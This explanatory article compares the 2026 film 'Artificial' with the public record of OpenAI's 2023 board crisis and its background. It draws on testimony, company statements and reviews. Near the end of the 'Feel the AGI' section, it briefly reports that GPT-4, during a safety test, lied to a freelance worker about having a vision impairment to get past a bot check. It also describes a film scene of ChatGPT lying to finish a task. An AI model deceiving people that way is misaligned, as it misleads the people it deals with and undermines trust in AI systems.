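# How the film "Artificial" portrays OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, compared with the documented record

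## The five days in November 2023, the film, and the evidence for each

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the night of 21 November the company had agreed to take him back. *Artificial*, a feature film directed by Luca Guadagnino and written by Simon Rich, covers those events and the twenty or so years that led up to them. The film opens in US cinemas on 25 December 2026. Until then, most of what outsiders know about its scenes comes from people who saw it at festivals. There is far more public evidence about the real events, but it also has gaps.

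### How a nonprofit board came to control the company

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab (Fortune, 2023). Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A nonprofit can accept donations but cannot sell shares. By 2017, the founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk wanted control, the others disagreed, and he left the board in 2018.

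In 2019 OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary, capped investors' returns, and put the nonprofit's directors in charge of it. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023 without getting a board seat. ChatGPT then turned the subsidiary into a very large consumer business, but the chain of command did not change. In its statement of 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) still described the nonprofit, which the board ran, as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". Half of the directors were independent and held no equity. The directors' duty was to the mission, and they could dismiss the chief executive if they thought he was bad for it, whatever the effect on the company's value.

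Six people sat on the board that November. Altman was OpenAI's chief executive, Brockman was its president and the board's chair, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman and took the chairmanship from Brockman at the same time. The four formed a majority, and OpenAI's bylaws let a majority remove a director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

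According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to pursue its stated mission as well as profit. The Foundation held 26% of the stock when the change took effect, slightly less than Microsoft, but it appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. Of the six, only Altman and D'Angelo still sit on the Foundation's board.

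### 17 to 21 November 2023

Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023) and Good Morning America's *4 days from fired to re-hired* (2023), published as soon as the crisis ended, list its events by date. Tech Brew (2023) and CNN (2023) add details about the weekend.

- Friday 17 November: OpenAI announces that Altman is leaving and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, will serve as interim chief executive. Brockman quits that evening.
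- Saturday 18 November: Investors reportedly press the board to reinstate Altman. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, tells staff in a memo that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance".
- Sunday 19 November: Altman goes back to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, and the talks break down. Late that night the company turns to Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming service Twitch, as its next interim chief executive, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posts that Altman and Brockman will join Microsoft.
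- Monday 20 November: Nearly all of OpenAI's staff sign a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigns and Altman returns. Sutskever signs this employee letter too, and writes on X that he regrets his part in the firing.
- Tuesday 21 November: Shortly after 10pm OpenAI announces an agreement in principle for Altman's return. The new board will consist of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, the former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo.

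Altman formally resumed the job on 29 November.

### The film

Andrew Garfield plays Altman, Yura Borisov plays Sutskever, and Mark Rylance plays Geoffrey Hinton, the AI scientist Sutskever studied under at the University of Toronto. Rich, the writer, is a humorist who used to work on the television comedy *Saturday Night Live*. Screen Daily reported that the world premiere was set for 5 October 2026 at the New York Film Festival, with a gala screening in London on 11 October. Neon is the distributor and bought the worldwide rights in June after Amazon MGM Studios dropped the film.

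Critics who have seen the film say it covers far more than the week of the board crisis. Cheshire (2026), in *NYFF 2026*, writes that it opens in Toronto in 2003, when a 17-year-old Sutskever walks into Hinton's lab, then moves through Google and the founding of OpenAI to its climax, the 2023 boardroom fight. Yorke (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times*, also says the film starts in 2003 and adds that it mostly takes Sutskever's point of view. Someone who had read only the advance notices could expect a drama set in a single week. Screen Daily summarized the film in one line as the story of how the board removed Altman in late 2023 and how he came back, although the same article also mentioned the festival's interest in how Altman and Sutskever met.

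A fair comparison has to cover two decades as well as the five days, and it has to allow for the film's fast pace. Cheshire, who admired the film, wrote that the script "necessarily condenses" a complex story. Viewpoint matters at least as much. The film follows Sutskever, who helped to remove Altman and then signed the letter demanding his return, so it will naturally give less room to people he seldom dealt with. These include Toner and McCauley, neither of whom he had met often, according to his 2025 testimony.

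### What the evidence about the real events can settle

The public record of what happened consists of company statements, testimony, interviews, books and news reports. OpenAI's own statements are the best evidence for formal acts, such as who dismissed whom, on what date, and who replaced them. The announcement of 17 November is the primary document for the dismissal and for the reason the board gave that day, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It contains no example of what he allegedly concealed. It is also unreliable on anything beyond the decision itself. The directors wrote that they expected "a seamless transition" and that Brockman would stay at the company, but he left within hours.

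In March 2024, OpenAI published its other important document on the firing, a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's findings. The new board had asked WilmerHale to examine the events, and its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) reported. Taylor and Summers, the two directors who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, as OpenAI had announced. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and one of them favors the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the November statement had accurately recounted the directors' decision and their reasons. But readers can't check the summary, which is only a few paragraphs long, against the documents the lawyers reviewed.

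Sworn testimony is better evidence of what people did and said in private than any company statement, and nearly all of it comes from one lawsuit. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning OpenAI's founding mission and profiting from it. They denied the accusation. The case appeared to have little to do with the firing, but a magistrate judge ruled that the events of November 2023 were relevant, according to OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy. Attorneys for both sides could therefore question witnesses about those events, first in depositions in 2025 and then in open court.

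The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, Scripps News reported. On 18 May, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The Decoder (2026) noted that, according to the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit. The case therefore produced a great deal of evidence about the firing, but neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman had misled his directors or which witness remembered the week correctly.

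The jury heard testimony, in person or by recording, from most of the central figures: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley, Murati and Nadella. It also saw documents from the time, which are in some ways more useful than the testimony because they preserve the exact words. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) describes a text exchange from the days after the firing in which Altman asked Murati how things were going and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." If a version of that exchange appears in the film, viewers can compare the two line by line.

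Sutskever's testimony is very strong evidence on whether the memos about Altman and Brockman existed, who wrote them and who was meant to read them. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces his deposition of 1 October 2025, in which he confirmed that he had written a 52-page document critical of Altman and sent it to the independent directors, and that he had written a similar one about Brockman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he confirmed the Altman document again before the jury in May 2026.

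Sutskever is a much weaker witness on whether the memos' contents were true. He said that most or all of the screenshots in the Altman memo had come from Murati. One passage, about Altman's departure from an earlier job, had gone from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever, who never asked Lightcap about it. Sutskever told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this." Altman told the jury that he disagreed with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest.

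Sutskever's testimony has other gaps. He could not recall when the directors had asked him for the material, or exactly what D'Angelo had said. His lawyer told him not to give a figure for his stake in OpenAI at the time of the firing. He also testified that he had stayed off the internet for most of the weekend after the vote and had not known at first about Microsoft's plan to take in Altman and the staff, so even a director with a vote missed some of the events. The public transcript is also incomplete. It skips from page 132 to page 166 and from page 169 to page 300, and it contains no answer as to why the board agreed to resign and reinstate Altman.

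Each lawyer's questions served a client, though both lines of questioning produced real information. Steven Molo, representing Musk, focused on the memos and on what Sutskever had thought of Altman. Eddy, representing OpenAI, asked about the directors' attendance at meetings, whether Sutskever had checked his claims, and whether the process had been sound. Sutskever called the process "rushed".

Interviews, public posts and messages to staff come next. They are good evidence of what someone wanted to say on a given day, but weaker evidence of what had happened, because nobody was cross-examining the speaker. Read on its own, Sutskever's post of 20 November 2023, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", seems to admit that the firing was a mistake. At the trial, he said he had signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed, which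 is different from having changed his mind about Altman. A scriptwriter who had only the post could have written a very different scene from one who had the testimony.

Two books published in 2025 cover the crisis at length: *The Optimist* by Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, and *Empire of AI* by the journalist Karen Hao. Reporting of this kind can describe private meetings that no official document covers. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a short summary of one behind-the-scenes account, dates the board's vote to 16 November, the day before the announcement. It also reports that Murati and other executives gave the directors thirty minutes to explain themselves or resign, and threatened to quit otherwise. Readers often cannot tell who supplied such details or whether a second person confirmed them. Testimony can settle some of these doubts, but an article is not confirmed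 just because lawyers use it as an exhibit. When Musk's lawyers showed Sutskever one of Hagey's newspaper articles as an exhibit, he said that he wasn't familiar with it.

News reports from the week itself are the best evidence for public events, but even they can be inexact. Axios lists Shear's appointment under 20 November and Good Morning America under 19 November. According to CNN, the news came out as Sunday night turned into Monday, which explains the difference, so a film could reasonably set it on either day.

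### What the evidence about the film can settle

Critics write to help readers decide whether to buy a ticket, usually after seeing the film once, and they are not checking it against court exhibits. Yorke writes that Hinton and Sutskever's work ended up at Google for $20 million. ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) gives the price as $44 million. One critic may have misheard the figure or looked it up afterwards, or characters may mention both numbers as bids in the auction Yorke describes. Neither figure is safe to quote as a line from the film.

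Cheshire dates the founding of OpenAI to 2016, but the company gives 2015. This appears to be Cheshire's mistake rather than the film's, because Yorke, writing about the same part of the story, describes Sutskever leaving Google to found OpenAI before the end of 2015. Details that several critics describe independently are more reliable, such as the early meeting between Sutskever and Hinton, which all three mention.

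When a source doesn't mention a person or event, it is harder to tell whether the film leaves them out. Cheshire's review does not mention Murati, who became interim chief executive, but she is in the film, and Yorke names Monica Barbaro in the part. Screen Daily and The A.V. Club's *Luca Guadagnino's Artificial will make world premiere at NYFF* both list Cooper Hoffman and Jason Schwartzman in the cast without saying whom they play. A claim that the film omits an event therefore needs a direct statement from someone who made the film or has seen it, while a claim that it omits a person can also rest on a full cast list. Trailers provide a little evidence about individual shots and lines, but the official teaser runs for 77 seconds and cannot show where anything falls in the story.

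### Five labels for the comparison

Five labels describe how a scene or character relates to the record. A scene may need two labels, for instance when the film shortens an argument that the participants also remember differently. The examples for "condensed", "reassigned" and "unsupported" are hypothetical.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | The record supports the scene or trait. | The board dismisses Altman in 2023 and he gets his job back. OpenAI announced both. |
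| Condensed | The film merges or shortens real events. | A single meeting stands in for several days of negotiation. |
| Reassigned | The film gives a real act or remark to a different person. | Murati writes the memo that Sutskever testified he wrote. |
| Contested | Participants' accounts conflict. | Sutskever's memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying"; Altman testified that he is honest. |
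| Unsupported | No public evidence for the scene has turned up, which does not prove that the writer invented it. | Two characters have a private talk that no participant, document or reporter has described. |

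## The film's story before 2023: Sutskever, Hinton, Altman and Musk

The film sets up the board crisis as the end of a friendship. Ilya Sutskever is a shy idealist, and Sam Altman is the first person to take him seriously. Altman flatters him, founds a company with him, and then takes it in a direction Sutskever can't accept. Bautista (2026), in *Reviews*, gives the fullest account of these earlier scenes and calls Sutskever the protagonist, despite what the trailer suggests. Bogen (2026), in *We saw 'Artificial' before everyone else*, sees him as the hero, fighting almost alone. Wales (2026), in *Artificial LFF review*, considers this a weakness as history because Altman comes off badly and Sutskever well, and calls the result "not fair or balanced".

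The script already told this story before shooting began. Dark Horizons' *More Details On Guadagnino's "Artificial" Film* relayed a report that the script showed Sutskever "leveraged, marginalized and ultimately betrayed" by Altman and by Silicon Valley's greed. Reshoots later made the film "markedly darker" than the script, according to Dark Horizons' *First Trailer*, so the early reports are unreliable on individual scenes.

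Several critics mention that the film's Sutskever is unable to lie. That trait looks too simple for the real Sutskever, who compiled his memo on Altman behind Altman's back. Keeping a secret isn't lying, but it takes guile that the character seems to lack.

### Toronto, 2003

In Yorke's description of the opening, Sutskever, 17, barges into Geoffrey Hinton's classroom to ask for a research job, and Hinton dismisses him. Moments later Sutskever barges back in and lists on the board the oversights in Hinton's research. Adams (2026), in *'Artificial' Spills the Guts of Tech-Creep Sam Altman's OpenAI*, says Sutskever rubs out Hinton's calculations to make room for his own. Mann (2026), in *Artificial*, dates the scene to 2012, probably confusing it with the later sale to Google.

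Hinton told his version in a 2024 interview with Joel Hellermark, a Swedish technology founder. Hinton recalled being in his office, probably on a Sunday, when he heard an urgent knock. It was Sutskever, then a student, who said he had been cooking fries all summer and would rather work in Hinton's lab. Hinton suggested making an appointment, but Sutskever asked to talk right away. Hinton gave him a paper on backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error so that the network can be corrected.

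About a week later, Sutskever came back and said he hadn't understood it. He found the calculus obvious, but was puzzled that Hinton didn't pass the results to a better optimizer, a smarter procedure for deciding how far to adjust each connection. Hinton recalled that the question kept researchers busy for years. Sutskever gave a much shorter account to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in 2023. He said that Hinton happened to teach at his university, so he went to find him, and they started working together almost at once.

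Sutskever's intrusion on Hinton is documented, but the film condenses a week into a moment. Neither man's account mentions the blackboard. The film shows the teenage Sutskever correcting Hinton's work, while Hinton remembered him asking a very good question.

### The sale to Google

Hinton, Sutskever and a third Toronto researcher, Alex Krizhevsky, auctioned their company by email in December 2012, during a conference at Lake Tahoe. Google bought it for $44 million. Cade Metz, a *New York Times* reporter, reconstructs the auction in his book *Genius Makers* (2021). ScreenAnarchy's figure is therefore correct, and Yorke's is too low.

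In the film, Bautista writes, Hinton turns down a richer offer from Baidu, the Chinese search company, because he fears it would use the research for weapons. Baidu was in fact a serious bidder, and Metz reports that Hinton stopped the auction while the price could still have risen, because he wanted to work at Google. The film's motive is harder to support, although it fits Hinton's long-standing objection to military funding of AI, which was one of his reasons for leaving the United States for Canada in the 1980s. Metz writes instead that Hinton cared more about finding the right home for the research than about the money.

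Krizhevsky may not appear in the film. Yorke calls the sellers a "duo", and ScreenAnarchy names only Hinton and Sutskever. The cast list on Surf Wiki, a copy of the film's Wikipedia article from June 2026, doesn't list him either, though it gives no role for several actors, including Cooper Koch and Nicholas Hamilton. Leaving him out would be a large omission, because he wrote the code for AlexNet, the image-recognition program whose victory in a 2012 contest made the three-person company worth bidding for. The breakthrough would look like the work of only Sutskever and his teacher, Hinton.

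### Hinton as the brake

Sutskever and Hinton begin to disagree while at Google. Mann describes a November 2014 meeting, with Chris O'Dowd playing the executive in charge, where Sutskever predicts AGI within "30 or 40 years". Hinton calls this "dangerous nonsense" and says AGI is at least 100 years away. According to The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn't pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI's origins*, Hinton also holds his student back out of concern for safety.

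The real Hinton's estimates were much closer to those of the film's Sutskever. In 2015 he told Raffi Khatchadourian of *The New Yorker* that he expected it no sooner than 2070, which was 55 years away. In 2023, on leaving Google, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away or longer. The film is partly right about his safety concerns. In the 2015 interview Hinton already expected governments to use AI to terrorize people, and admitted that he continued his work because discovery was too tempting. But he didn't start campaigning about the danger of AI escaping human control until 2023. The film gives him that worry years early, and by exaggerating the gap between the two men, it leaves Sutskever without an ally when Altman arrives.

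The film also makes Google seem slower to invest in AI than it was. Yorke writes that the Google executive played by O'Dowd can't see how the company could make money from AI. But Google had bought the London AI lab DeepMind for several hundred million dollars in January 2014, ten months before the meeting in the film.

### The recruitment in 2015

Garfield's Altman recruits Sutskever by making him feel understood. In Bautista's account, he caresses Sutskever's hand over dinner while praising his vision. On a hike, Altman tells Sutskever that the Golden Gate Bridge became possible only once engineers could make long enough cables, and that OpenAI will make the cables for the future. Musk is there to help, though The A.V. Club describes him as skeptical.

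The dinner was real. Greg Brockman wrote in a 2016 blog post, *My path to OpenAI*, that he, Altman, Musk, Sutskever and several others met in Menlo Park in the summer of 2015 to discuss whether a new lab could still compete. The caress and the speech about the bridge in the film are unsupported. Brockman also confirms that OpenAI's first headquarters was his apartment, a detail Mann enjoyed.

Accounts differ on who persuaded Sutskever to join OpenAI. Musk told CNBC in May 2023 that he had been instrumental. He said Sutskever changed his mind several times while Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, tried to keep him at Google, and called it one of the hardest recruiting battles he had ever fought. Musk had an obvious interest in this version, since he was arguing at the time that OpenAI owed its existence to him. Even so, by showing Altman doing nearly all the recruiting, the film favors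 one side of the dispute, whether or not the filmmakers meant it to.

Sutskever's reasons for leaving Google also differ between the film and the record. In the film, according to The A.V. Club, he feels underappreciated there. The real Google fought to keep him. He told *The New York Times* in 2018 that he had turned down offers worth several times what OpenAI paid him, which was more than $1.9 million in 2016. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary and so a weak source, gives the pitch to early employees as "You're going to save the world." The Atlantic's *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* similarly says the founders wanted to build a superintelligence safely before a big technology company recklessly rushed to build one for its own ends. The film makes friendship with Altman the reason Sutskever joins, so their later quarrel has to be a betrayal.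 Someone who joined for the founders' aim could fall out with Altman over policy without ever having been charmed by him.

### Musk's exit, and what Sutskever wrote in 2017

*'Artificial': Luca Guadagnino's OpenAI Movie Struggled to Find a Studio* (Ruimy, 2025) relays the journalist Matt Belloni's account of the script. In that account, Musk appears in a few scenes and worries more about his malfunctioning driverless Tesla than about runaway AI. After failing to merge OpenAI into Tesla, he withdraws his money and mostly disappears from the story. Bautista confirms that the finished film includes Musk's exit, followed by OpenAI's pursuit of Microsoft.

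Emails that OpenAI published in March 2024 document the merger attempt. One that Musk forwarded in early 2018 contains a proposal that the lab attach itself to Tesla as its "cash cow". In OpenAI's account, unlike in the script, Musk withheld funds before he proposed the merger, during the 2017 argument over control. Musk disputes OpenAI's wider story.

Sutskever's part in that argument matters more for the film's portrait of him. Musk had demanded majority control, and Sutskever objected that this risked an "AGI dictatorship" in a September 2017 email he sent on behalf of himself and Brockman. Musk's lawsuit later made the email public. In the half addressed to Altman, Sutskever asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, noted that Altman's stated reasons kept changing, and questioned whether AGI was really his main motivation.

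Adams describes the film's Sutskever as "the absolute last person to notice" what sort of people he has joined. The real Sutskever put his doubts to Altman in writing six years before voting to fire him. He stayed, so he must have set those doubts aside or decided he could live with them. That makes him less innocent than the film's character, and none of the critics describes a similar scene in the film.

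Critics disagree about Ike Barinholtz's Musk, mostly over whether a caricature belongs in this film. Cheshire found the performance "so broad it almost doesn't work". ScreenAnarchy called the parody "especially jarring" and likened the writing to *Saturday Night Live*. Wales thought the portrayal was the film's biggest flaw and wasn't sure that Guadagnino had meant the audience to laugh. Mann's audience laughed every time Musk entered, and Mann counted that in the film's favor. Gohil (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Is a Sharp, Darkly Comic Drama (LFF)*, also liked the performance and called Barinholtz "an absolute delight". The caricature makes it easy to miss that the real Musk's demand for control in 2017 was serious.

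### Dario Amodei

Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, is a minor character. Yorke says that Will Angus plays him and that the character arrives from Google some months after OpenAI's founding, as Amodei did in 2016. Bautista adds that Altman plays down Amodei's departure, like Musk's, as letting people do what they are most comfortable with.

That line is close to what OpenAI said in December 2020. In its announcement, OpenAI quoted Altman wishing Amodei well and looking forward to working together, and explained that Amodei and a few colleagues were planning a project with less focus on products. Amodei gave a similarly mild explanation in 2024, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to build your own.

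Later reporting is harsher. According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, Amodei had concluded, as Sutskever did in his memos, that Altman lied. Altman disputes this. Outsiders had already seen the exit as a turning point. In *Is OpenAI OK?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern dates his doubts about the company's future to the news of the "Anthropic defections" in 2021. Amodei's departure could have served as a precedent in the film's plot, since a senior researcher who distrusted Altman had already chosen to leave rather than fight.

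### "Feel the AGI!"

One scene changes the documented record of the "Feel the AGI" chant. Adams writes that Altman, "around campfires and keggers", gets the entire company to chant "Feel the AGI!" Bautista describes Sutskever burning an effigy at a company retreat, trying to turn his colleagues toward AI that helps humanity, until chants of "Feel the AGI" drown him out. Bautista also mentions Altman rallying the staff with cult-like chants.

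The documented record attributes the "feel the AGI" chant to Sutskever. Citing unnamed employees, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic*, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), that the phrase was his constant refrain and that he led employees in chanting it at the company's 2022 holiday party. MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?* is more cautious, presenting the attribution as something people say about him. The *Atlantic* article was easy for a screenwriter to find. It came out during the five days of the crisis, and by 20 November Willison (2023), a software developer with a widely read blog, was recommending it as "outstanding reporting".

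The same article describes the effigy. Sutskever commissioned it from a local artist to represent an AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, and burned it at a retreat for OpenAI's leaders in 2023. The scene therefore merges a party and a retreat that were months apart, and gives Sutskever's chant to Altman. Neither review rules out an earlier scene in which Sutskever coins the phrase and Altman picks it up. That would make the change smaller, but Altman would still lead the crowd.

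Giving the chant to Altman shows him with followers. Adams describes him building "a cult of exactly one", and the chant is the clearest evidence in the review that anyone has joined. Without it, he is a persuasive executive whose staff like him. The change also removes Sutskever's fervor, or at least the public side of it. Hao and Warzel's sources described a man who behaved like a spiritual leader, both longed for and feared AGI, and held ceremonies expressing each feeling within about a year. In the film, Sutskever keeps the fear, while Altman expresses the longing. The scene is clear, with the chant drowning out Sutskever's warning, but the real Sutskever had helped create the mood that later alarmed him. The film may also have transferred the bunker from Sutskever to Altman. Adams calls it Altman's, whereas Fortune (2025) quotes Sutskever telling his team in 2023 that they would build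 one.

A smaller scene from the same part of the film also favors Sutskever. Bautista writes that when ChatGPT lies to complete a task, Sutskever insists on telling the public, while his colleagues fear a panic that never comes. The nearest real event is an outside safety test of GPT-4, the model behind a later version of ChatGPT. The model told a worker on a freelance site that it had a vision impairment, to get help with a test designed to block bots. OpenAI disclosed this in the technical report it released with the model in March 2023. The idea that Sutskever had to fight for the disclosure is unsupported.

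### Hinton and Musk when the crisis came

Neither man had a vote or any known part in the November 2023 decision, and Hinton had never worked at OpenAI. Yorke describes Rylance's character as a voice of reason who follows Sutskever through the story, and The A.V. Club says that events prove his caution right. At a press conference in October 2024, on the day he won the Nobel Prize in Physics, the real Hinton said he was particularly proud that one of his students had fired Altman, though Sutskever had publicly regretted doing so. Hinton added that Altman had turned out to care much less about safety than about profit.

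Musk had been off OpenAI's board for more than five years and was building a competitor, xAI, which gave him a commercial interest in OpenAI's troubles. During the five days of the crisis, he posted on X that he was very worried, and that Sutskever had a good moral compass and wouldn't have taken such drastic action unless he thought it absolutely necessary. The film takes a similar view of Sutskever.

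## Who is on screen: directors, executives and investors

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, three of the six directors in November 2023, appear in the film. It is unclear whether Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, who cast three of the four votes against Altman, also appear. The film does include the board, since Wales writes that Altman doesn't share its ethical concerns about his product, but Wales doesn't name any of those three.

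The cast lists don't identify every role. *'Artificial' Reviews Are In* (Stern, 2026), published two days after the premiere, matches Garfield, Borisov, Barbaro, Barinholtz and Rylance to real people but names six more actors without their roles. Critics identify three of those roles: Cooper Hoffman plays "Greg", Jason Schwartzman plays "Zeke" and Chris O'Dowd plays "John". The roles of Zosia Mamet, Billie Lourd, Cooper Koch, Thaddea Graham and Angus Imrie are not established. Mamet, Lourd and Graham are women, so Toner and McCauley could still be characters in the film.

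| Participant | Part in the real events | Part on screen | Source for the screen version | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive and director; fired, then reinstated | Andrew Garfield plays a charmer accused of lying and stirring up division | Wales | Documented (firing and return); contested (his honesty) |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and director; voted to fire Altman, then signed the employee letter | Yura Borisov plays the protagonist, whose misgivings lead to the firing | Bautista | Documented (his misgivings and his vote) |
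| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer; first interim chief executive; backed Altman's return | Monica Barbaro plays a skeptic at odds with Altman | Yorke; Wales | Documented (her doubts); her part in the five days not established |
| Greg Brockman | President and chair of the board; lost the chair and quit | Cooper Hoffman plays "Greg", who works at the company | Wales | Documented (his place at OpenAI); his part in the five days not established |
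| Helen Toner | Independent director; voted to fire Altman | Not established | None | Not established |
| Tasha McCauley | Independent director; voted to fire Altman | Not established | None | Not established |
| Adam D'Angelo | Independent director; voted to fire Altman, then joined the new board | Not established | None | Not established |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft's chief executive; offered Altman and Brockman jobs | Altman courts him over dinner; actor not established | Bautista | Documented (the courtship); unsupported (the dinner) |
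| Emmett Shear | Second interim chief executive | Not established | None | Not established |
| Bret Taylor | Chair of the new board | Not established | None | Not established |
| Larry Summers | Member of the new board | Not established | None | Not established |

Shear, Taylor and Summers became involved only in the last two or three days of the crisis, so a screenwriter short of time could easily leave them out. Stern describes the film as focusing on the five days, which would make their absence noticeable. But Wales, who had seen the film, wanted more of the events of 2023 than it offered.

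### John, Zeke and the investors

O'Dowd's John, the Google executive who can't see how to make money from AI, may be based on John Giannandrea, who led Google's work on machine intelligence in the mid-2010s. None of the filmmakers has confirmed the link, and a first name as common as John is weak evidence. If Giannandrea is the model, the portrait is unfair. Google put him in charge of search, its core business, in 2016, and observers at the time saw the appointment as a sign of how much the company was betting on machine learning.

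Zeke is harder to match to a real person. Bautista describes him as a disillusioned PhD whose pessimism contrasts with Sutskever's optimism. Zeke warns that governments and corporations could use AI to control the population, or that AI could become humanity's master. No director or senior executive involved in the five days had that name, so he is probably an invention or a blend of several people. Thinking about the long-term dangers of AI was part of Toner's job, and she had a vote on the board. If the audience hears the case for caution mainly from Zeke and Hinton, it hears it from characters who had no power to fire anyone.

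Nadella appears under his own name. Bautista mentions the courting of Microsoft and a scene in which Altman chats with Nadella about cricket at an expensive restaurant. The topic suits Nadella, who played for his school team in Hyderabad and wrote in his 2017 book, *Hit Refresh*, about what the game had taught him. The real courtship began at a 2018 conference in Sun Valley, Idaho, where Altman ran into Nadella in a stairwell and pitched OpenAI to him, *Fortune* reported in January 2023.

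Like Microsoft, the venture capital firms Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures had invested in OpenAI and pressed for Altman's return. Bautista says that Sutskever sides with venture capitalists in the film but doesn't name any, so it's unclear whether either firm appears. If Nadella is the only character representing investors, the pressure on the board will look like one powerful man's intervention, when it actually came from several firms at once and from employees who owned shares.

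### Mira Murati

Critics agree on Murati's attitude but not on how much she matters. Yorke calls her skeptical and pairs her with Hinton as a voice of reason and perhaps of conscience. Wales writes that Murati and Sutskever both turn against Altman because he puts profit before safety, but also "really had no idea" what Murati did at the company. Gohil praises Barbaro's performance. Adams mainly recalls the men's "school-yard titters and bashful blushes" when Murati first walks in, a joke about the men that tells the audience nothing about Murati.

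Murati ran much of OpenAI. An engineer born in Albania, she had worked on Tesla's Model X before joining the company in 2018 as a vice president. She became chief technology officer in 2022, and the teams behind ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E worked under her. Bautista refers to a scene about the hiring of "CTO Mira Murati". If the film has her join with that title, the script has condensed the four years of promotions that gave her opinion of Altman its weight.

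Murati's skepticism is documented. Besides the screenshots that Sutskever said came from her, she wrote Altman a private memo questioning his management. *The New York Times* reported in March 2024 on the memo and that she had shared her concerns with the board. In a message to staff that she posted on X, Murati denied going to the board. She wrote that directors had come to her, that she had told them only what she had already told Altman, and that she had fought their decision to fire him.

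Her actions during the five days fit that answer. As interim chief executive she tried to bring Altman back, and then she signed the employee letter. She could have distrusted Altman and still believed that firing him without warning would wreck the company, so her record is consistent. But it makes her hard to fit into a story with two sides. Yorke writes that the contest pitting Sutskever and Hinton against Altman and Musk gradually overshadows everyone else, including Murati.

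Like Sutskever, Murati supplied evidence against Altman and signed the letter demanding his return. She had less say than Sutskever because she wasn't a director and had no vote. Gohil admires the way Borisov shows a man caught between his fears about AI and his loyalty to colleagues, and much the same could be said of the real Murati. If the film made her only the voice of reason, she would be more consistent than she was in life, and the audience would miss the best evidence that the choice was hard, which is that an executive who shared some of the directors' doubts thought they had acted wrongly.

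### Greg Brockman

Wales was equally unsure what Hoffman's character did at OpenAI. The real Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe before he co-founded OpenAI, and he kept writing code as its president. Although he chaired the board, his fellow directors voted without telling him, and no one at the company except Altman had a clearer personal grievance.

Brockman had also been Sutskever's friend. They sided against Musk and questioned Altman together in the 2017 email, and Sutskever officiated at Brockman's wedding at OpenAI's office in 2019. Four years later, Sutskever wrote a memo against Brockman. Gohil thinks the film works best when it focuses on the trust between Altman and Sutskever, which matters more to her than the corporate dispute. Sutskever's break with Brockman was just as dramatic, and it is better documented than some of the scenes in the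 film. It is unclear how much of it the film includes, though one publicity still shows Hoffman beside Garfield.

### Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo

The three independent directors came to the board by different routes. D'Angelo and McCauley joined in 2018, and Toner in 2021.

D'Angelo was the Silicon Valley insider. He went to school with Mark Zuckerberg, became Facebook's chief technology officer, and left to co-found Quora. By 2023 Quora also ran Poe, an app that gives users access to chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, which made D'Angelo a customer of the company he helped oversee. He also became a competitor in early November 2023, when OpenAI announced that its users could build custom chatbots, as Poe's users already could.

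McCauley had worked in robotics and run GeoSim Systems, which makes 3D models of cities. In 2023 she joined the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. She is married to the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

Toner, an Australian, had studied China's AI industry in Beijing and advised a large charitable foundation on AI policy before moving to Georgetown. OpenAI praised her thinking about long-term risks when it announced her appointment. She later quarreled with Altman over a research paper.

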